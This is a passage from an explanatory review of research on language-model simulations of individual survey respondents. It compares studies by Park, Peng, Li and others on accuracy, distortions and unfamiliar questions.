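- *Over-constraint*: how strongly the answers to one question predict the answers to another, measured as an average correlation. Real people combine opinions more freely than simulated ones.
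- *Dimensionality collapse*: how much of the variation among people a single underlying scale can account for.
- *Ideological sorting*: how closely attitudes follow a person's place between liberal and conservative.
- *Effect size inflation*: how many times too large the simulated effects are in experiments.
- *Hyper-rationality*: how much closer the choices in the games are to the most profitable ones than people's choices were.

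| Distortion | Demographic persona | Combined replica | Real people | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Dimensionality collapse | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
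| Effect size inflation | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The study's summary figure is that replicas close a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic personas and the real people, but that gap is large to begin with. The combined replicas still link attitudes to ideology about one and a half times as strongly as the people do. A developer's panel of replicas would therefore include too few conservatives who want strict rules on companies, or liberals who distrust regulators.

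Old survey data describes a group's answers better than replicas do, if the survey asked the same questions. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on 132 shared questions. On average, about 7% of the 2022 answers would have to change for the two distributions to match, compared with about 11% of the replicas' combined answers. The 2022 survey can't predict what any individual will say, and it has no answers to new questions.

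### Five experiments

The overstated effects come from five published experiments that the participants and the replicas both completed. In one, people read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medicines, either on purpose or by accident, and the researchers recorded whether they then chose to work on a task about blame. In another, people remembered either stepping into a quarrel between friends or staying out of it, and rated how much good that had done.

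The researchers measured each effect as the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In the quarrel experiment, the real effect was 0.90, which is large, but the combined replicas produced 5.18, which would mean the two groups' ratings hardly overlapped. In the medicine experiment, the real effect was 0.41 and the replicas produced 0.81. The researchers estimate that about 37% of the 4.9-fold median inflation comes from variance compression, which makes effects larger by reducing the standard deviation they are divided by, and that the rest comes from larger differences between the conditions.

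The combined replicas' effects correlated 0.92 with the effects among people. This result is weak because it rests on only five experiments, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The largest effect came from the same experiment in both groups, as did the smallest. The medicine experiment had the second-largest effect among people but the fourth-largest among replicas, although the three middle effects among people were so close (0.33 to 0.41) that their order means little.

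The most encouraging result comes from the experiment with the smallest effect. The original study found that people were more willing to harm a stranger for money when he was described impersonally. Park and colleagues found no clear effect among their participants, and neither the interview replicas nor the combined replicas showed one. The demographic personas did, possibly because the hypothesis sounds plausible.

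Anyone who used these simulations to plan a study would still recruit far too few people. One experiment tested whether people who imagine having more power over a client are less trusting. Detecting the real effect reliably takes 145 people in each group, but a calculation based on the combined replicas' effect gives 8. The fine-tuned model's median inflation was only 1.0, but it had trained on other participants' answers to these same experiments, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

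### What changed between the two versions

The largest change came from replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by an average of 4.1 points across the different kinds of simulation. Demographic personas gained almost as much as combined replicas, so the newer model is better at guessing people's answers but apparently no better at using what a particular person said. Although Claude predicted individuals more accurately, it made some group-level distortions worse. The interview replicas' effects were 3.3 times too large with GPT-4o and 5.2 times too large with Claude, and demographic personas had almost no variance compression with GPT-4o but more with Claude.

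Park and colleagues registered their plan on 5 June 2024, as data collection began. They predicted that interview replicas would be more accurate than random guesses, demographic personas and simulations built from a short self-description. The prediction held for the General Social Survey and for personality overall, but not for the games. The plan did not include survey replicas, combined replicas or the table of distortions, so the current version's headline results are exploratory. This matters more for the 53.5%, which depends on which distortions the researchers chose to include. The 72.8% rests on more than 150,000 answers, so being exploratory doesn't make it doubtful.

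The researchers also corrected several mistakes. In 2024 they had reported that experimental effects among the interview replicas correlated 0.98 with those among real people. A script had inflated the effects in the medicine experiment about 23-fold, for people and replicas alike, and the corrected correlation for GPT-4o is 0.68. Another mistake had raised the interview replicas' correlation on the General Social Survey from 0.61 to 0.74. The researchers write that the corrections did not materially change their results. That is fair for accuracy, but the fall from 0.98 to 0.68 seems material to their claim about experiments.

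Several of the researchers now have a financial interest in simulating people. Park, Liang and Bernstein are cofounders of Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and Willer holds equity in it. Kamphorst, who joined for the revision, is a cofounder of Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 and describe it as a vendor of synthetic respondents. Park and colleagues say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

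Much of the revision is awkward for a company in that business, including the failure in the games, the inflated effects and the comparison with the 2022 survey. The researchers also write that their findings do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. They have published their code and aggregate results, and other academics can apply for the participants' questionnaire answers. But they have not publicly released the interview transcripts, so a team that wants to test interview replicas independently will probably have to conduct its own interviews.

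## Do replicas hold up when other teams test them?

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, so other teams have mostly tested replicas built from surveys. Several of the tests below use a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Twin-2K-500*. In early 2025 they paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to complete four online surveys, which took almost two and a half hours in total. The first three contained 500 questions, more than half of them about personality. The rest included tests of reasoning, choices about money, classic experiments on errors of judgment, and offers of 40 products at various prices. The fourth survey repeated the experiments and product offers to measure how consistently people answered.

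Toubia and colleagues gave each person's other answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had it predict how the person had responded to the experiments and offers. Unlike Park and colleagues, they gave partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, where the largest possible error is six points, a replica that is off by one point scores 83%. The replicas scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people's own answers in the fourth survey. Their normalised accuracy was about 88%, close to Park and colleagues' 85%.

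However, random guessing was the only simple method in the comparison, so the result didn't show how much of the accuracy came from the person's answers and how much from GPT's general idea of what people say. At least some of the replicas' answers had little to do with the individuals. One question was whether to take a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of their replicas did.

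### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparisons in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Several of them, including Toubia, had helped create the dataset, so they were testing their own replicas. They invited the same participants to 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

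| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (with partial credit) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person (base model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over the base model. The difference between the survey replicas and the demographic personas was so small that it could easily be chance.

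Partial credit explains some of this, because it rewards any simulation that stays near the middle of the scale. Suppose people's answers spread evenly from 1 to 7. A simulation that always answers 4 will be exactly right one time in seven but score 71%. With a baseline that high, better information about individuals may hardly change the score.

The correlation across people is more sensitive to such information, and the survey replicas clearly beat the demographic personas on this measure. (The base model's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) But the replicas' correlation of 0.197 is low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

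The replicas were also poor at estimating averages. They missed the real average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking about ten people. The replicas' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Correlations were higher for questions about reasoning, personality and technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer sounds more respectable. Peng and colleagues describe other distortions, including overly favourable views of technology and lower accuracy for people with less education or income.

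Experts had trouble predicting what the replicas would do. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five of the experiments. The effect among people fell within the margin of error of the experts' average forecast in all five experiments, but the effect among replicas did so in only two. So even a researcher who knows a subject well may not notice when replicas are wrong about it.

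### Better ranking without better answers

It may seem odd that the survey answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who have similar demographics and rate how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Person's answer | Demographic persona | Survey replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 4 | 3 | 5 |

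The demographic personas and the survey replicas are equally accurate, each one point off for both people. But only the survey replicas show that the second person feels less in control than the first. The real data for the same question were similar. The correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full set of answers, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A developer could use such replicas to find the participants most opposed to a new feature and then call them, but not to determine what each participant actually thinks of it.

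### Closer to the base model than to the person

Peng and colleagues also tested whether a replica's answers resemble the person's more than they resemble generic ones. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between them. The survey replicas' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they copied, but only 0.175 away from the base model's and 0.132 away from the demographic personas'. Peng and colleagues conclude that the replicas stay too close to the base model, which they call "insufficient individuation", and rely heavily on demographic stereotypes when they do depart from it.

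A replica can fail this test even when no replica with the same information could do better. Suppose that, among people with identical survey answers, half answer 2 to a new question and half answer 6, and that the base model answers 4. No predictor given only those survey answers can tell the two groups apart, and 4 is as good a guess as any. But a replica that answers 4 fails the test, because it is two points from every person and gives the same answer as the base model.

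The same problem arises with more realistic answers. Suppose people's answers follow a bell curve, the base model always gives the average answer, and a predictor makes the best possible use of its information. If the predictor's answers have a correlation of *r* with people's actual answers, its typical distance from the base model is proportional to *r* and its typical distance from the person is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), so it is closer to the person than to the base model only if *r* is above about 0.71.

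Nothing Peng and colleagues tried came near that level. They trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to each outcome, and gave it the same information about each person that the replicas had. Even with 650 participants to train on, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. So the distance test mostly confirms that the 500 answers contained little information about these particular outcomes, as the low correlations had already shown. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 used that information poorly.

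The XGBoost comparison also reveals an agreement between two papers that otherwise seem far apart. The survey replicas' correlation was about equal to XGBoost's after training on 180 participants. In Park and colleagues' data, a similar method needed about 200 participants to match the survey or interview replicas. In both studies, then, a replica was roughly as useful for predicting individuals as putting the new question to 200 other people first. (For accuracy, Peng and colleagues' figure is lower, at about 75.)

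### Park and colleagues find the reverse

The current version of Park and colleagues' study includes its own forms of both tests, based on exact matches instead of distance. On the General Social Survey, their combined replicas gave the same answer as the person 73% of the time and the same answer as the base model 64% of the time. Demographic personas matched the base model more often (75%) than the person (61%). People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. These figures come from 200 of the participants.

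In the stereotyping test, combined replicas agreed with the person more often than with a demographic persona, but only by 3.6 percentage points. Simulations built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed with the persona more often, by 15.6 points.

Park and colleagues say the failure of their demographic personas replicates Peng and colleagues' finding. But the replicas that failed in Peng and colleagues' study had more than 500 answers in the prompt, so the two teams do disagree about how much detailed information helps. There are several possible reasons.

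### Interviews or surveys?

Only Park and colleagues had interviews, but that can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ. Park and colleagues' survey replicas, built without interviews, were as accurate as their interview replicas. Those survey replicas beat demographic personas by 8.9 points, while Peng and colleagues' beat theirs by 0.2 points.

The amount of material doesn't explain it either. Peng and colleagues' prompts contained about 128,000 characters on each person, perhaps three times as much text as the 6,500 or so words that Park and colleagues' participants spoke. Peng and colleagues also found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked roughly as well as the full record.

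Interviews could still have an advantage on subjects that surveys miss, and other teams have begun to test simulations built from them. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites Wang and Siu's validation study of interview-based simulations for product discovery, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. But product discovery, which means finding out what customers want from a product, is a narrow task, and results on it would be weak evidence of how well the simulations answer moral or political questions.

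### Would a newer model have done better?

When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, which is much more capable than the GPT-4.1 model Peng and colleagues used, demographic personas improved almost as much as combined replicas. So the advantage of detailed information was already there with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the Twin-2K-500 data. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off. Centaur, which other researchers had trained specifically to predict human behaviour, did worse than GPT.

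In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated Toubia and colleagues' original test with six other models, several of them from 2026. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best model was hardly better than the original 71.7%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. The models differed more in how many of the 16 classic experimental effects they reproduced, which ranged from five to eleven.

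Claude Opus 5.5 is more capable than any of these models and might do somewhat better on Peng and colleagues' questions. But a year or so of model progress made little difference to how well the replicas predicted individuals on this dataset.

### Two kinds of correlation

Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in Park and colleagues' study were calculated across questions for each person, while their own were calculated across people for each question. The first kind can be high with very little information about the individual, as the personality results showed.

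On personality, Park and colleagues' interview replicas scored 0.83 for correlation across questions and 0.56 for correlation across people. Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern in the Twin-2K-500 data, where correlations across questions were medium to large and most of those across people were small.

So Park and colleagues' 0.83 isn't comparable with Peng and colleagues' 0.20. But the like-for-like figure, 0.56, is still much higher than 0.20, and the two papers also got opposite results on the individuation test, which doesn't use correlations.

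### How close the questions are to the input

The more convincing explanation is that Park and colleagues' replicas answered questions much more closely related to the information in their prompts. Their survey replicas predicted a person's answer to one General Social Survey question from that person's other answers on the survey, and accuracy fell by about four points when the prompt left out the whole block of related questions. Peng and colleagues predicted responses to new studies, on subjects such as luxury goods and privacy, mostly from personality scales and reasoning tests.

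Two other tests fall between these extremes. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They took 949 answers from each person and randomly set aside 183 of the questions as a test. Three small open models answered these questions for 500 people, with up to all 766 remaining answers in the prompt. The models' best accuracy was 78.8%, using partial credit much like Peng and colleagues'. Their best correlation across people was 0.59, three times Peng and colleagues' average. In one set of runs with Qwen 3, the full set of answers beat the base model by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 in Peng and colleagues' study.

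When one survey is split at random, the prompt tends to include questions closely related to each test question. If someone has said they rent a flat, for example, a model can guess their answers to many other housing questions well. The German questions were also largely factual, and fewer than 4% of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality.

Kinzinger and Hartmann found that the replicas' accuracy depended mostly on how many answers the prompt included. They had expected answers to the questions that divide respondents most evenly to be the most informative, but the replicas did just as well when answers were added in random order. We would expect this if a replica mainly needs an answer to a question closely related to the test question, since each added answer makes it more likely that the prompt contains one.

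Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, ran a harder test with a Dutch panel called LISS. They used answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers to a different type of questionnaire. In the main test, the replicas used answers from one-off surveys to predict answers to recurring questionnaires on subjects such as health, religion and work. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of 500 people's answers exactly. The best replicas, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash and received a profile of the person plus the earlier answers most relevant to each question, matched 53.6%. The three models tested differed by less than three percentage points when given this material.

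The gain from adding survey answers to demographics was larger when the questions were closer to the input:

| Test | Questions to predict | Demographics only | With survey answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (GPT-4.1) | New studies on other subjects | 74.6% | 74.8% | 0.2 |
| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | A different type of questionnaire | 50.7% | 53.1% | 2.4 |
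| Kinzinger and Hartmann (Qwen 3) | Random questions from the same survey | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 |
| Park and colleagues (Claude Opus 5.5) | The same survey, with related answers in the prompt | 60.4% | 69.3% | 8.9 |

The four tests differ in many other ways, including the countries, the models and the amount of demographic information. The first and third rows use partial credit, while the second and fourth count only exact matches. But the pattern also holds between tests scored the same way. The gain was 5.6 points for Kinzinger and Hartmann against 0.2 for Peng and colleagues, and 8.9 for Park and colleagues against 2.4 for Jia and colleagues. The test that hid related questions is stronger evidence than these comparisons, because the people, the model and the scoring stayed the same.

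Zhang and Ma's work on personality also fits this explanation. They had models answer a personality questionnaire as particular people, and varied the facts about each person in the prompt. Including the person's answers to questions closely related to personality worked nearly as well as including all the information the researchers had, and much better than including demographics alone.

### Matching the group

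The same kind of information can also help a simulation describe a group more accurately. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,461 people from a European survey of adults aged 50 and over. They gave a small open model, Qwen 3 14B, about 175 of each person's answers and had it predict 15 others on retirement, money, health and similar topics. They removed only the target question from the prompt and left related ones in.

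On average, about 42% of the demographic personas' answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 28% of the survey replicas' answers. The survey replicas did better on 12 of the 15 questions. The test was only partly independent, because Kamphorst and Bernstein also worked on Park and colleagues' study.

Results for individuals were weaker. One question asked people how likely they were to be working full time after age 63. Their real answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the survey replicas' answers and 0.08 with the demographic personas' answers. A conventional statistical method reached 0.44 after training on other participants' answers to the same question.

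Jia and colleagues also found that personal information brought the distribution of answers much closer to the real one. But their replicas failed to reproduce which people answer alike. The researchers grouped the real respondents by similarity of answers, did the same with the replicas, and compared the groupings. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, most scores were close to 0 and the highest was 0.13. A company that used these replicas to divide its customers into types would therefore get mostly the wrong types.

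A replica's scores also don't necessarily mean the same thing as a person's. A personality questionnaire measures each trait with several questions, some of which indicate the trait better than others. In Zhang and Ma's comparisons, more than half of the questions were linked to their trait significantly more strongly or more weakly among replicas than among people. A person and their replica may therefore get the same openness score for different reasons.

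### Who can check the data

Peng and colleagues object that nobody outside Park and colleagues' team can judge how much the interviews overlap with the test questions, because outsiders don't have the transcripts. Park and colleagues have since reported their own checks, which found that participants had stated the answer to about one test question in ten during the interview and had given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. This supports the view that the test questions were relatively close to the interviews. But outsiders still can't run the interview replicas on new questions or try a stricter definition of overlap.

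There are good reasons to keep the transcripts private. A two-hour life story is hard to make anonymous, even with the names changed, and the participants agreed only to academic use. For 25 years after the study, they can also ask to have their data removed. Peng and colleagues could publish their data and code because survey answers are easier to anonymise. Anyone who thinks a better prompt or model would change the result can test that on their replicas.

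Researchers could settle the disagreement directly by interviewing the Twin-2K-500 participants and repeating the 19 studies with replicas built from the interviews. This would show whether a life story helps predict responses that 500 survey answers could not. For now, only Peng and colleagues could do it, because they can't share the identifiers that other researchers would need to contact the participants.

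## What happens when the question is unfamiliar?

Replicas do best on questions close to what a person has already said, but developers would mostly want them for cases that nobody has ever put to that person. A question can be unfamiliar in four ways, which cause different problems. The falsified safety record could be an example of any of them:

- *A new question on a covered topic.* The interviewee talked at length about safety at work, but not about false records.
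- *A new topic.* The interviewee talked about family, health and money, and work hardly came up.
- *New facts.* The interviewee has already said that the assistant should only warn the worker. The researcher now adds that the same valve leaked last year.
- *No view yet.* The interviewee has never considered whether software should report its user, so a replica has no existing opinion to match.

### Fifty-four people and three policies

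*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested new questions, new topics and new facts on the same people. The researchers recruited more than 120 people online and kept the 54 who passed their quality checks. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras, and zoning rules that would allow denser housing.

Participants rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10 and how much various reasons mattered to them from 1 to 5. The questionnaire then changed one condition and asked for new ratings. Huxiu's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives examples of these changes: local rents fall by 10–15%, universal healthcare saves a family $3,000 a year, or the authorities keep camera footage for only 48 hours. Next, a chatbot interviewed the participants. It kept a map of the causes and effects each person mentioned and used it to choose follow-up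 questions. Each interview produced 8 to 20 questions and answers.

The benchmark has 1,742 test items. In 356, a model infers a current belief from the interview, such as whether the person thinks more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. In the other 1,386, it predicts the person's ratings under a changed condition. These predictions count as correct if they are within two points of the person's own rating on the ten-point scale, or one point on the five-point scale.

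| Source of the answers | Current beliefs | Ratings under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.89% | 43.12% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| GPT-4o with the person's own material | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| Best system tested | 77.56% | 68.61% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.84% | 85.66% |

On current beliefs, the best system was one that repeated the most relevant exchanges alongside the full interview. It came within about 7 points of people's own consistency. On new conditions the best was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell 17 points short. Measured from the commonest answer, the best systems covered 62% of the distance to the retest on current beliefs but only 38% on new conditions. (The commonest answer was often far off when it missed, so it is a weaker rival on new conditions than its 58%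 suggests.)

The retest figures are uncertain. Only 18 participants came back after two weeks, and Li and colleagues used 13 of them after checking that their demographic details matched. The 95% confidence intervals start at about 80% for current beliefs and 81% for new conditions. The shortfall could therefore be as small as two or three points on current beliefs, but it would still be about twelve on new conditions.

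These models are now well behind the best available. A better model might not help much with current beliefs, since a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 73.4%. It may help more with new conditions, where Claude and GPT-5.1 beat the Qwen models by eight points or more.

### An interview about something else

To test new topics, Li and colleagues gave the models a participant's interview on one policy and asked about a different policy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.66% to 58.56% on current beliefs, and from 63.11% to 44.64% on new conditions.

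With demographics alone, GPT-4o scored 58.49% on current beliefs. An interview on a different topic therefore added almost nothing to accuracy on current beliefs, and only about five points on new conditions. In the worst case, a Qwen model that predicted zoning answers from the surveillance interviews got 24.84% right, well below random guessing.

Giving GPT-4o another participant's interview on the right topic helped just as little. Its accuracy on new conditions was 39.30%, about the same as with demographics only. The gains therefore came only from what the individual had said about that policy.

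Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and do not learn how a person reasons in general. They may be right, but the drop could also occur because people's priorities change with the topic. Someone who puts freedom first when the subject is cameras may put safety first when it is healthcare. An interview about cameras would then mislead both people and models about that person's views on healthcare.

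These interviews were also short and covered a single policy. A two-hour life story, like those Park and colleagues collected, seems likely to work better for topics that never came up in the interview. But on social and moral attitudes, their simulations built from life stories scored only four points higher than demographic personas.

### Which new facts change a person's mind

Predicting a change of mind means predicting both whether a person's view will change and in which direction. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted the direction correctly 88.89% of the time, but was right about whether there would be a change only 49.36% of the time. Its usual mistake was to predict that people's views would not change.

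This makes sense if interviews reveal what people care about but not how much of it they need. Someone who worries about the cost of universal healthcare will presumably like it more if it saves money. It is much harder to tell from a transcript whether saving $3,000 a year would be enough, and the person may not know either.

Longer interviews didn't solve the problem. With five exchanges in the prompt, models averaged 71.1% on current beliefs and 66.2% on new conditions. The full interview added 5.2 points on current beliefs, although with 54 people that could be chance. On new conditions, the average never moved by more than a point, whatever the interview's length. Removing the most informative exchanges did more harm than replacing later ones with unrelated text, and many participants had given their decisive reasons early. On healthcare and surveillance, extra material made one model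 more confident in its wrong predictions.

Other simulations make the opposite mistake and change their answers too readily. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, built replicas of 341 people from demographics and personality scores alone. Each replica rated a political statement, was shown the ratings its person had seen from other participants, and could then revise its own. Across 12 open models, the replicas changed their ratings more than people did, and in 11 of them the replicas also moved towards the group more consistently. Each replica's changes correlated only weakly with those of the person it copied.

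The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, described people differently and tested different kinds of influence. A model may rely on whatever is most prominent in its prompt, which would explain both results. It would repeat the firm opinions in a long interview, but follow other people's ratings if the prompt contained only those and a few traits. Either way, the replica is poor at identifying the people who will change.

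*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes simulations of real Twitter users that reproduced how individuals' opinions developed over time in two datasets, and attributes this mainly to the users' own traits. But people who keep posting about a subject have probably settled on a view of it, and their earlier posts are on the same topic.

HugAgent's participants were also predicting their own reactions. They said how they would feel if healthcare saved them $3,000, without actually receiving the money. A replica could match all of these answers and still be wrong about what the person would think after the policy took effect.

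### Well-known questions are easier

A question can be new to the person but familiar to the model, because the model's training data describes how people usually respond. Peng and colleagues tested their replicas on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they get if they do nothing. The replicas showed a strong default effect in a classic 2003 experiment on organ donation but did not reproduce it in a new experiment. Peng and colleagues think the classic result probably leaked into the replicas' answers from the training data.

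One pair of experiments can't rule out other differences between the two tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust a replica that has passed only famous tests. A model that gives human-looking answers to the trolley problem may be repeating text from its training data.

Opinion polls show a similar pattern. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulations failing. The company did publish its prompt and question wording. Despite the paper's title, the latest experiment used invented respondents, not replicas of real people. The team drew 1,000 profiles from census records, used statistical models to add each one's likely party, ideology and past vote, and had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability of each answer to 16 questions.

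| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of money | 4.6 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 points |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 points |
| How much people had heard about the strike on Venezuela | 12.8 points |

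An error of about two points is roughly what a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on a question about Venezuela, which concerned an event after the model's training data ended. That question asked what people had heard, not what they thought, so it is weak evidence about opinions on new subjects. Novelty also can't be the whole explanation, because the simulation did worse on statehood for Washington, D.C., which Americans have argued about for decades, than on a new military operation in Iran. Morris and colleagues explain the results by saying that the method works when party loyalty largely decides the answer.

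The team added current news to the prompts, which made most answers worse. The briefing included an estimate of national opinion, and the simulated respondents' answers converged on it, as if the briefing were a set of instructions. This resembles the conformity in Proma and colleagues' study. It also makes it less likely that old replicas can be kept current by telling them what has happened since the interview.

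Everyday questions that don't divide the parties can be even harder. In an earlier Verasight test with 52 questions, most of them outside politics, the average error was 14.5 points. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that in that test, 43% of real respondents called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, while every simulated respondent did. The model had only demographic traits to work from, so replicas built from richer material might do better.

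Even with such material, models still attribute knowledge to people who lack it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a preregistered test in which simulated respondents had answers from the previous year's survey in their prompts and were asked 22 questions that survey hadn't included. Without further training, the model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about one of the survey's subjects, but the actual figure was 56%. Pew's researchers found the same pattern with factual questions. A replica may therefore give an informed opinion on behalf of someone who has never heard of the issue.

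### Questions on which people have no view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers don't reflect real opinions. His evidence came from Americans who had answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had picked a side at random. If everyone either holds a fixed view or picks at random, only about 6 people in 20 held a fixed view. The other 14 picked at random, and 7 of them happened to pick the same side both times.

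Converse found that people's second answers predicted their third answers no better than their first answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have been the better predictor. Converse called the random answers "non-attitudes".

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to people who rate chatbot answers for use in training. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but even sophisticated people may have no stable opinion on a question they have never considered.

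Simulated respondents seem to say "don't know" too rarely when a question is unfamiliar. In Morris and colleagues' first experiment, personas asked about local zoning rules almost never said it, and their answers put the wrong side in the lead. For the later experiment, the researchers told the model to expect "don't know" 18–35% of the time for obscure policies. That is sensible, but it means the simulation can't be used to discover how many people have no view, because the researchers put that information into it.

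Other political scientists think people have real opinions but give unstable answers because the questions are vague or badly worded. Jenke and King (2026) tested both explanations in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* and rejected both as the main cause. In 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-choice question again a few minutes later. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election study made no significant difference. The researchers also doubt that so many people lack opinions on major issues, because decades of surveys have found consistent patterns in those opinions.

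The researchers' own explanation is that human choice is partly random. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and asked them to vote in four races on that information alone. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% of people did not. Many people seem to choose an option about as often as they think it is right, so someone who is 75% sure would answer the other way about a quarter of the time.

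How accurate a replica can be depends on why people's answers are unstable. Suppose, as Converse might, that 46% of people answer as if tossing a coin and the other 54% never change their answers. When asked again, half of the coin-tossers, or 23% of everyone, will change their answer. A perfect replica would match all of the steady people and half of the coin-tossers, or 77% of everyone. Suppose instead that each person leans toward one answer and gives it 87% of the time. The share who change is 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, which is again about 23%, but a replica that always gave the likelier answer would match 87%. Test-retest agreement is the same in both cases, so researchers can't use it to determine which limit applies.

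Jenke and King mostly asked about candidates and public policies, and they accept that everyone lacks a preference on some subjects. Converse could therefore still be right about a question as new as whether an AI assistant should report its user.

### Preferences that form during the question

Another explanation, from psychologists who study decisions, is that people often form a preference while they are answering. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic illustrates this with an old joke about a baseball umpire who says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them," meaning that his call makes each one a ball or a strike.

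The best-known evidence comes from experiments with bets, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

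Slovic argues that people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win, whereas people who choose between bets focus more on the odds. Economists who ran their own experiment to discredit the result found it again. Later experiments eliminated it only in markets where people repeated the task, saw the consequences and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone answering a survey about AI for the first time has none of that experience.

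People still have values to draw on when a question is unfamiliar. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, write that people must build specific preferences "from more basic values". A person may have been certain for thirty years that lying about safety is wrong and that nobody should inform on a colleague. If a colleague falsifies a safety record, the person has to choose between those values, and the choice may depend on which one the question brings to mind.

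### What a replica could still get right

If no answer exists before someone asks, a replica can't be accurate about the person's existing verdict. It could still be accurate about other things:

- *The answer to a particular question.* A replica could predict what the person would say to this wording, with these options, today. Researchers can check this by asking.
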